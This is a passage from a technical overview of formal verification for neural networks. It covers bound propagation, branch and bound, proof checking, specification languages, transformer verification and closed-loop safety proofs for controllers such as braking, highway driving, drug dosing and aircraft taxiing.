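These constraints force a = z when δ is 1 and a = 0 when δ is 0. The solver first lets δ take fractional values, which is equivalent to replacing the last two constraints with a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so a ≤ z/2 + 1, and the solver's first estimate of the maximum of f is 3. It then tries whole values of δ and finds a maximum of 2.

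Tighter bounds l and u leave the solver less work. If we knew only that z lay between −10 and 10, the first estimate would be 11 instead of 3. Tools therefore compute good bounds first. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, which bounds each unit with zonotopes and uses mixed-integer programming only if the bounds don't settle the question. The network used to test this combination had 150 units.

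### Bound propagation

Computing bounds on the output takes much less computation than solving the problem exactly, and sometimes the bounds are enough to prove the property. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, each unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and f lies between 0 and 4. This doesn't prove f ≤ 2.5. Reaching the bound of 4 would require z₁ and z₂ to both be 2, but z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

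Linear relaxation keeps track of some of these dependencies. Tools such as CROWN and DeepPoly enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the one from the mixed-integer encoding, a ≤ z/2 + 1. The lower line is a ≥ αz, where α can be any slope between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper lines gives

f ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The result is better than 4 because the x₂ terms cancel, but it still doesn't prove the property. In a deeper network, the tool works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its lines until the bound depends only on the network's inputs.

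A verifier can also propagate zonotopes through a network. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, zonotopes represent a ReLU exactly if it stays on or off across its input range, and approximate it if that range crosses zero. In the example, zonotopes also give an upper bound of 3.

Linear relaxation reaches 3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Each unit actually outputs 1 there, but the relaxation allows 1.5 because it considers each unit separately and uses only the bounds of −2 and 2 on its input z. Jordan, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, call this neglect of interactions between units a key drawback of verifiers based on relaxed optimisation problems. Their method splits a deep network into many two-layer networks and uses zonotopes to preserve some of these interactions.

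### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split one unit into its "on" and "off" cases and compute new bounds for each. In the example:

1. With unit 1 off, f = relu(z₂), which is at most 2. This case is finished.
2. With unit 1 on, f ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can be as large as 3. This case needs another split.
3. With both units on, f = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With unit 1 on and unit 2 off, f = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Both cases are finished.

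The proof took three final cases instead of four because the verifier did not need to split unit 2 when unit 1 was off. On a large network, a good bound near the top of the tree can remove very many cases. The method is complete for ReLU networks, since splitting every unit leaves only linear problems.

α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear relaxation, and its name refers to two sets of numbers that it tunes to get tighter bounds. The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. They make no difference to the upper bound on f, which uses only upper lines, but they would if the network subtracted its units. For relu(z₁) − relu(z₂), a slope of 1 gives an upper bound of 3, while a slope of 0 gives 2, which is the true maximum.

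The β values let the bounds account for earlier splits. For example, the largest value of 2x₁ + x₂ over the whole square is 3. In the part where unit 1 is off, z₁ is at most zero, so subtracting z₁ can't make the expression smaller. This gives 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = x₁ ≤ 1. A β value is the multiple of z₁ to subtract, and the tool searches for the multiple that gives the lowest upper bound.

A graphics processor can compute bounds for many cases at once, and Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in their 2026 competition used this combination of bound propagation and branch and bound. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) say the practical limit is the processor's memory, because standard implementations must fit the network's weights and the coefficients of its relaxation on one device.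 They adapt methods for training large models so that several devices can share the work.

### Star sets

A star set is a zonotope whose coefficients can be subject to additional linear constraints. In reachability analysis, cutting a zonotope usually produces a shape that isn't a zonotope. Star sets avoid this problem because cutting one with a straight line only adds a constraint, so the result is another star set.

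To analyse a network exactly, the tool cuts the set in two at each undecided unit. The unit leaves one piece unchanged and outputs zero on the other. In the example, the square becomes two stars after unit 1 and four after unit 2, which are the triangles in the table. The tool then finds the largest value of f on each.

The stars describe every counterexample, whereas other methods, such as branch and bound, stop at the first. If the property had been f ≤ 1.5, the answer would include the whole part of the right-hand triangle where x₁ is above 0.75. An engineer can then see how much of the input set is unsafe. However, the number of stars can double at every undecided unit, so NNV, a verifier based on star sets, tries over-approximations first and exact analysis last.

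### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the network's error over a small region around each example, rather than just the error on the example itself, as ordinary training does. This bound is often computed with intervals. Certified training favours weights for which the bounds are tight, but restricts what the network can learn.

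Ladner and colleagues report standard and certified accuracy for image classifiers trained in this way. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proved that the answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to a given amount, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Images | Allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
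|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary training can reach more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Protecting a network against changes of 8 steps, which are hard for a person to notice, therefore reduces accuracy by well over a third.

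The wide network has higher standard accuracy than the normal one, but its certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower. It isn't necessarily less robust, because its share of undecided images is 7.8 points higher, so the verifier's time limit could account for the whole difference.

### Checking the verifier's answer

Verifiers are complicated programs that use rounded arithmetic, and they sometimes give wrong answers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it needs to supply other evidence.

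In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) have the verifier output its tree of case splits, with a short proof of contradiction for each final case. When both units in the example are on, a counterexample would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, but x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling the second inequality and combining it with the first gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. The proof for this case only has to record the multipliers, 1 for the first inequality and 2 for the second. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The checker only has to go through the tree, multiplying and adding. If rounding errors made the verifier's proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

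The proofs can be very long. Isac and colleagues note that a method for always keeping them to polynomial size would settle a major open problem by showing that NP = coNP, which may be false. Producing them also slows the verifier down. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) says that recording a proof takes extra memory and means switching off some of the verifier's optimisations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average reductions in proof size of 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark.

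The checker can have bugs too. The original one for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that the new checker is correct. The new checker is slower because it uses exact arithmetic. In 2026, Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer published further work on generating and checking proofs. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

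Even a checked proof may not hold for the network that runs, because most verifiers treat the weights and inputs as real numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of additions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites an algorithm that finds floating-point counterexamples to properties proven over the real numbers. It also cites networks with deliberate backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

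### What to prove

The most common specification for image classifiers is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given example. It is popular partly because it is easy to write for any classifier and any labelled image.

Robustness is weak evidence of safety, though. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust. Even if the label on the original image is correct, the proof covers only tiny changes to that image, and a pedestrian who moves slightly to the left changes many pixels by much more than 8 steps. No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust around every possible input, because it has to switch between labels somewhere.

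A car's camera system should detect every pedestrian. Stating this requirement formally would take a formula that picks out exactly the arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, which is why engineers train a network instead. Cordeiro and colleagues make the more general point that in most cases there is no precise definition of the inputs a network will meet in operation. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example, and there may be hundreds of millions of examples.

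Controllers are easier to specify because their inputs are physical quantities. The property proved earlier for the toy braking controller was a simple condition on speed and distance. Engineers wrote similar rules for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the field's oldest benchmark.

Cordeiro and colleagues also describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities people care about and the numbers that enter the network. If a network represents "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier will typically consider every value in between, including meaningless values such as 0.97. The gap is much wider for text. One competition benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network to classify them. The proof covers a box containing the numbers for one sentence and a set of generated paraphrases. Another paraphrase may fall outside the box, and some points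 inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

### VNN-LIB, the language for writing properties

Most verifiers accept properties written in VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues made four complaints about its first version:

- It could refer to only one network at a time, and not to that network's hidden units.
- It was extremely wordy. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could fill a couple of thousand lines.
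- It had no formal definition, and neither does the ONNX format that it relies on. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence.
- It had no way to refer to a dataset.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out a new version with a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning, and checked its consistency with the theorem prover Agda. After a line giving the version number, the example property looks like this:

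```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line requires an output *above* 2.5 because the query describes a counterexample. If the verifier finds that no input satisfies all the assertions, it has proven the property. The word `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding. An author who wants a proof about the network as it runs can write `float32` instead, but many existing verifiers can't yet give sound answers to such queries.

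The new version can also describe several networks, or several copies of one, so users can compare two runs. For the braking controller, a user could declare two copies, give them the same distance but different speeds, and check whether the faster car ever brakes less. Previously, users had to merge the copies into one large network, so the verifier could not reuse its bounds and checked a different file from the one in the product. Queries can now also refer to hidden units and to networks with several inputs, such as an image and a list of measurements.

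VNN-LIB 2.0 queries are still long, because they have to constrain each pixel separately, and they still cannot refer to a dataset of images. Higher-level languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR address both problems and generate the low-level queries automatically. Within months, every benchmark in the competition's main track was available in VNN-LIB 2.0. Neither the new format nor the higher-level languages provide a formal definition of what counts as a pedestrian in an image.

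### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, then apply a smooth function, so splitting neurons into on and off cases cannot make the network linear. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) says that approximation errors build up across these layers until the bounds are too loose to be informative. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

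Several papers from 2026 try to prove properties of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters in its smallest version. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the model's next word stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input text. At a radius of 0.002, its method certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor chosen by testing. A factor of 1.5 certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, sampling and attacks found no wrong certificates.

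Other attempts narrow the problem. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to GPT-2 and other language models one block of layers at a time. This takes a median of about 1.4 minutes per block and sample on a laptop. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a model of GPT-2's size and replaces a mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program. It then proves properties of the modified model on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and states that this does not verify the original GPT-2. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Thanh Le and Nguyen work towards a set representation suited to large GPT models.

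Even with better bounds, someone must still decide which inputs to cover. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or word fragments, so there are about 2.5 billion possible inputs of two tokens and more than 10²³ of five. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that checking every text up to a given length is infeasible, and that verification is tractable only if a formal rule, such as a grammar, describes the inputs. To verify that a model never gives dangerous advice, somebody would have to write such a rule for the inputs and another for what counts as dangerous.

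## Proving a neural network and the machine it controls together

The toy braking controller satisfied its open-loop property and still hit the obstacle, because the property covered only one decision and a crash results from a series of them. A closed-loop proof has to cover the network and the plant together over the whole series.

One approach is to alternate between two existing tools. At each control step, a network verifier bounds the commands that the network could give from the current set of states. A reachability tool then bounds the states that the machine could reach under those commands by the next step. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *POLAR-Express* that this needs no new technique, and that its correctness follows easily from that of the two tools. However, the approach loses precision very quickly.

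### How joining two tools loses precision

Suppose the state is a single number x and each step adds the network's command u to x. The network computes u = −x/2, so every step halves x. If x starts in [−1, 1], the true set of possible values shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and [−0.25, 0.25] after two.

The network verifier correctly bounds u within [−0.5, 0.5]. If the reachability tool receives only this interval, it has to include the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, even though the network outputs −0.5 at x = 1. The tool therefore computes an interval for x of [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and [−2.25, 2.25] after two. After ten steps its interval is about ±58, while the true interval is about ±0.001.

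The problem arises because the tool has lost the connection between x and u. A better network verifier would not help, because the bound on u was already exact. The wrapping effect is not involved, since with one variable there is no shape to rotate. The tool can keep the connection by writing x and u in terms of the same quantity. If x = a, then u = −a/2, and the next state is a/2.

Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters on 30 combinations of plant and network. They joined α,β-CROWN to Flow\* in the simple way, and the pair settled 2 of the 30, both by showing that the property was false. Their own tool, POLAR-Express, keeps the connection and settled all 30. On an adaptive cruise control problem, the pair ran for half an hour without reaching an answer, while POLAR-Express found a proof in under three seconds. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for every tool, including their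 own, so the exact margin deserves some caution.

### Ways of keeping the connection

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the network into a hybrid automaton, so that one tool can verify it together with the machine it controls. The method relies on the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth activation function whose slope is always σ(1 − σ). If a neuron's weighted sum is z, and a variable g starts at 0.5 and follows the equation g′ = z·g(1 − g) for one unit of artificial time, g ends at exactly σ(z). For z = 2, that is about 0.88.

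Each layer of the network becomes a mode in which all its units evolve together, and the jump to the next mode computes the next layer's sums. A tool such as Flow\* can then analyse the network and the plant as one automaton. The method also works for hyperbolic tangent activations, but not for ReLU. A layer of N units needs 2N extra variables.

Ivanov and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to reverse up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The usual test of success is an average reward of at least 90 over 100 runs. They instead required a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4, using a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. They divided the range into 13 intervals. Verisig verified 12 of them in about three hours in total, but failed on the interval from −0.6 to −0.59. The property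 was false there, since a run from −0.6 had a reward of only 88.

They also proved that a small drone with six state variables stays within 32 centimetres of its planned path if it starts anywhere in a square 10 centimetres wide. This took 16 proofs and seven and a half hours. One of the 16 took 31 minutes. Wang and colleagues later ran a version of the same problem from the same starting square on a different computer, where Verisig 2.0 took 16 minutes and POLAR-Express took 13 seconds.

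When a tool uses star sets, a ReLU network's output within one on-off pattern is a linear function of the star's coefficients, so the tool can add the state and the command exactly. However, a star may split at each unit that could be either on or off, and these splits multiply over time. If each star splits into four at every control step, there are about a million stars after ten steps.

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) report in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* that early methods merged the pieces into one convex set or box, which often caused large over-approximations. Wang and colleagues tried NNV, the verifier based on star sets, on 29 problems, and it settled none of them.

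ReachNN keeps track of how the network's outputs depend on its inputs by approximating the whole network with one polynomial, built from the network's outputs at sample points. With ten points per variable, two variables need 100 samples and twelve need a trillion. Wang and colleagues say that such methods cannot handle more than a few dimensions.

*POLAR* (2021), which describes the predecessor of POLAR-Express, avoids this by passing Taylor models through the network one layer at a time, which produces a polynomial in the *initial* state plus an error interval. ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, where it has a corner, so the tool uses Bernstein polynomials, which only require a continuous function.

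For z between −1 and 1, the quadratic Bernstein polynomial for relu(z) is (z + 1)²/4. It is never below ReLU, and the largest gap is 1/4, at z = 0. POLAR-Express moves the curve down by half that gap, which leaves an error of ±1/8. A zonotope encloses the same ReLU between two parallel lines, which leaves an error of ±1/4.

A more accurate approximation of one unit can give a worse result for the whole network. In one example from Wang and colleagues, one polynomial approximated a sigmoid more accurately than another, but produced almost twice the other's error after the tool combined it with the previous layer. The tool therefore tries two kinds of polynomial and keeps whichever gives the smaller error after the combination.

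The error intervals can also lose the connection between x and u. Suppose a tool approximates the halving network to within 0.01. The polynomial part of the state still halves at each step, but if the tool treats the accumulated error as an ordinary interval, that interval grows by 50% at each step and gains another 0.01. After ten steps the error is ±1.13, wider than the initial set. POLAR reduces this problem inside the network by recording how each layer transforms the errors, and converts them to a plain interval only at the output.

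CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose coefficients can be raised to powers and multiplied together. These can represent curves, such as the points (α, α²), which ordinary zonotopes cannot. Kochdumper and colleagues approximate each unit by a quadratic, which for the ReLU above is again (z + 1)²/4. They compute the image of the set under the quadratic exactly, then add the approximation error.

CORA gave a definite answer on 25 of the 28 problems that Wang and colleagues tried it on, although they class it with the tools that bound only the range of the states. The way a tool represents its sets therefore seems to matter as much as that classification. Wang and colleagues also found signs of unsoundness in CORA. On QUAD20, their largest problem, some simulated runs left the sets that CORA had computed, which cannot happen if the sets are true over-approximations. QUAD20 has twelve state variables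 and a network with three layers of 64 units. POLAR-Express verified it in nine minutes, and none of the other tools succeeded.

### Why unlimited time is harder

All these methods compute a fixed number of control steps. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues say in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that reachability tools rarely compute more than a few hundred steps. For a controller that runs ten times a second, 300 steps cover half a minute.

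If the network uses ReLUs and the plant is linear and moves in discrete steps, any fixed number of steps can be written as one larger ReLU network, so a complete verifier can decide whether a property holds over those steps. Decidability is less clear for sigmoid networks, even without a plant. Ivanov and colleagues proved that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights. For deeper networks, their proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about exponentials.

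The general problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a network of simple piecewise-linear units can simulate any computer program if its outputs become its next inputs, so a general verification algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Verifying timed automata with a stopwatch is undecidable for the same reason.

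Many individual systems are still easy to prove safe forever. In the halving example, every state in [−1, 1] moves to a state in [−0.5, 0.5], which is inside [−1, 1]. Checking this single step is enough to prove that no run starting in [−1, 1] ever leaves it.

### Learned certificates

One way to generalise this argument is to train a second network as a barrier certificate. A verifier then checks the barrier conditions over the whole region of interest. Suppose the unsafe states in the halving example are those with |x| ≥ 2. Then h = |x| − 1 is a suitable certificate, because it is at most zero on [−1, 1], is positive at every unsafe state, and never rises when x halves. It is also a small ReLU network, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

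Checking that h never rises is an open-loop problem. The verifier builds a combined network that takes x, computes the command and the next state, and outputs the change in h. It must then prove that this output is never positive. Continuous plants are harder because the check involves the slope of h and the equations of motion.

A network can also serve as a Lyapunov function, which is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. Such a function proves that the system settles at its target. In the halving example, |x| is a Lyapunov function because it halves at every step. Near the target, the required decrease shrinks to zero and even slightly loose bounds would make the proof fail, so developers usually exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the proof.

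Developers typically train either kind of certificate by penalising violations at sampled states and adding any counterexamples the verifier finds to the training data. The final check covers runs of any length, but it has to hold at every state in the region, including many that no run would visit. The check becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows.

Daggitt and colleagues object that the central part of the safety argument is then an unverified network. This is a serious problem if developers only test the certificate on samples. If a sound verifier has checked its conditions at every state, the proof is valid, although a person may learn little from reading the certificate.

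### Contracts between a theorem prover and a network verifier

Composition splits the proof into two parts:

1. In a theorem prover, someone proves that the machine is safe with *any* controller that satisfies a certain condition, called the contract.
2. A network verifier proves that the actual network satisfies the contract.

For the halving example, the contract could be "whenever |x| ≤ 1, |x + u| ≤ 1". By induction, any controller that satisfies this keeps x in [−1, 1] forever. The network verifier only has to consider one decision, and the contract preserves the connection between x and u because it includes both.

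#### A car on a highway

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied this approach to a case study published for the ABZ conference. A car with a neural controller shares a single lane with another car. They proved safety both for driving ahead and for driving behind, but verified networks only for driving behind. Their model makes these assumptions:

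- Both cars drive at speeds between zero and a fixed maximum.
- The front car can change its acceleration at any moment, and can brake at up to B.
- The following car's controller runs at least once every T seconds.
- The following car can always brake at b or more, where b may be less than B.
- The controller receives the correct positions and speeds.

Write v for the following car's speed, w for the front car's speed and L for the length of a car. The following car may accelerate at A if the distance between the two positions is more than

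L + v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) − w²/(2B).

This is the earlier distance formula for a stationary obstacle, plus a car's length, minus the front car's shortest stopping distance. Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that a controller following these rules never causes a collision, for any trip length and any allowed parameter values.

ModelPlex, a technique built on the same logic, then turned the proof into a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. The network scores braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Most network verifiers cannot handle the squared speeds in the formula, so the team used NCubeV, which accepts polynomials. This stage assumes that the surrounding software carries out the chosen action correctly and, when there are more than two cars, that each car beyond the front one is faster than the car behind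 it.

The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. Their "brake" action only lowered a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when it "braked". Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly. When that network failed verification, they trained a second one on harder traffic, in which cars often braked suddenly.

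| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 tests with the front car braking hard | 996 | 0 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions of inputs that violate the contract | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes reproduced from those regions in normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced with the front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Neither network satisfied the contract, so the safety theorem does not apply to either. The second network's result is more worrying, because a thousand tests without a crash would have looked reassuring. But the number of violating regions is a poor measure of risk, because the regions can differ in size and the verifier searches all the conditions the contract covers, including those that rarely occur in traffic.

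Prebet and colleagues trace the first network's failures to the simulator, where cars in front rarely brake hard and the car's own brakes always work at full strength. In 221 of the cases found with the second network, the simulated car crashed even when it braked, which contradicted the theorem. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps.

The contract can also protect a network that fails verification. In runtime assurance, a simple trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the system becomes unsafe. Prebet and colleagues tested two monitors on the first network. When the network chose an action that violated the contract, one monitor braked instead, and the other substituted the network's highest-scoring permitted action. The car did not crash with either monitor in 1,000 runs with the front car braking hard. Both monitors were Python prototypes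 without a verified compiler. The second was also meant to check that traffic behaved as the model predicted, but the simulator differed from the model so often that the team had to relax this check.

#### A crosswind and a drug dose

Daggitt and colleagues wanted software to connect the two parts of the proof. The only earlier line of work they had found that used composition for systems of this kind, by Teuber and others, joined the parts by hand on paper. Teuber is an author of both studies described here. In Daggitt and colleagues' approach, an engineer writes the contract once in Vehicle. The compiler translates it into queries for the network verifier Marabou and definitions for any of four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

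Their first example is a car in a crosswind, on a road that extends 3 units to either side of its centre. At each step the wind changes by at most 1, and the sensor's reading of the car's position is wrong by at most 0.25. The car moves as follows:

- new position = position + velocity + wind
- new velocity = velocity + u

Write s for the latest sensor reading and r for the one before. The contract requires |u + 2s − r| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. Combining the equations for two successive steps gives

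next position = change in wind − 2(latest sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + (u + 2s − r).

The four terms are at most 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1.25 in size, so their sum is at most 3 and the car stays on the road. Its next reading is at most 3.25 from zero, so the contract applies again, and the same argument works for every later step. The wind can become arbitrarily strong, because only its changes appear in the formula. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in all four theorem provers.

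Their second example is a device that gives a patient vancomycin, an antibiotic, at regular intervals. The network sets each dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units. The patient model treats the body as a single compartment that absorbs and eliminates the drug at fixed rates.

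The contract requires that the current concentration plus the *peak* concentration from the new dose not exceed a safe limit. The interval between doses must be at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. When a new dose is given, the concentration from earlier doses can therefore only fall, so the total stays within the limit. Daggitt and colleagues proved this for any number of doses in about 1,200 lines of Rocq, and Marabou verified that the network satisfies the contract. They believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover to cover a neural controller of a continuous system over unlimited time.

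The contract only prevents doses that are negative or too large. A network that never gave any drug would satisfy it, so meeting the contract doesn't show that the device would treat an infection. Daggitt and colleagues trained their network from the specification to show that some network could meet it.

The theorem provers also accept Marabou's result as an assumption, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the conclusion. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle at least checks that the network file has not changed since verification. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import the proofs that network verifiers can now produce, so that the theorem prover can check both parts. They also plan to add verifiers that handle polynomials, because contracts like the highway one require them.

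### Comparing the routes

| Route | Time horizon | State variables | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig | About 100 steps for Mountain Car | 2 to 6 | Two layers of 16 units for Mountain Car |
| POLAR-Express | 10 to 150 steps in most tests | 2 to 12 | Up to three layers of 100 units, or of 64 with 12 variables |
| Learned certificate | Unlimited | Few, because the check covers every state in the region | The controller and the certificate together |
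| Composition: highway | Unlimited | 4 (two positions and two speeds) | Two layers of 16 units; failed the contract |
| Composition: drug dose | Unlimited | 1 concentration, which depends on all earlier doses | Layers of 128 and 64 units; met the contract |

Composition removes the time limit but takes more human work. Someone has to find a contract that is strong enough to guarantee safety and weak enough for a network to satisfy, and then prove that it works. The reachability tools need only a model, an initial set and suitable settings. A bounded proof may be enough for a manoeuvre that ends after a few seconds, such as an emergency stop, but a car that follows traffic for hours needs a contract or a certificate.

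Large networks remain difficult to verify with any of these methods. Prebet and colleagues say that NCubeV's computation grows exponentially with the network's size, which is why they limited their second network to 32 hidden units. The largest network that met its contract, the drug-dosing network, has only five inputs and about 9,000 weights and biases.

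## Proofs for systems that see through a camera

The highway proof assumed that the controller received correct positions and speeds. Many vehicles get this information from a camera and a perception network, which estimates the vehicle's position from each image. A proof about such a vehicle has to allow for wrong estimates.

The usual test case is TaxiNet, a network from an experimental Boeing system that steers an aeroplane along the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 24-layer network that takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. It outputs two numbers, the plane's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to that line in degrees. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

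The number of inputs is one obstacle to a proof. Even for an image of 128 grey pixels, splitting each pixel's range in half gives 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Another obstacle is that no equation gives the image from position alone, because the same spot on the taxiway looks different in rain, at dusk or with fresh skid marks.

The network's task is also hard to specify. As with pedestrians, nobody has a formula that gives the correct answer from the pixels, and local robustness covers only tiny changes to a labelled image. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) points out that the requirement for the whole vehicle is much simpler. A lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, but "the car stays in its lane" is a condition on the car's position. Researchers therefore try to prove properties of the whole vehicle,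 and need something to take the place of the camera in the proof.

### Generating or drawing the images

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network. They trained this network, the generator, to produce runway images while a second network learned to tell its images from the training images. The generator's inputs are the plane's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that account for other variation, such as how much of a painted dash is visible.

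They worked with a smaller control network than TaxiNet, which did the same job from images of 8 by 16 grey pixels. Joining the generator to this network gave a single network with four inputs, small enough for existing verifiers. The proof then had three steps:

1. They divided the plane's possible distances and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every position in the cell and every image that the generator could produce there.
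3. The equations of motion gave the cells that the plane could enter next.

This method loses the connection between state and command, as the simple combination of two tools did in the halving example. Here the loss is limited because it occurs within one small cell at a time.

The runway extends 10 metres to either side of its centre line. Katz and colleagues proved that a plane starting anywhere on the runway never leaves it, provided that its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that a plane starting within 10 degrees of straight ahead reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. At 5 metres per second, the plane travels 80 metres in that time.

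The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. The worst match differed slightly in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is encouraging, but the control network could still respond differently to a training image than to its closest match. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

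Other teams calculate the image from geometry. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several such methods. One represents the surroundings as triangles and groups the camera positions that give exactly the same image. It took about an hour on scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, although a later version that handles sets of images together scales much better. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) instead bounds the value of each pixel as objects in the scene move, then carries these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. Geometric models don't depend on training images, but they are only as accurate as the modelled scene, which may not include glare or a dirty lens.

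### Using measured error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues removed both the camera and the network from the model. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, sorted its outputs into a few ranges, and counted how often it confused one range with another. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
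| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the distance from the centre line. In their model, each estimate is a random draw from these tables. The controller responds to the estimate, the plane moves, and the process repeats. PRISM, a program that analyses such random processes, computes the probability that the plane breaks a safety limit within a given number of steps.

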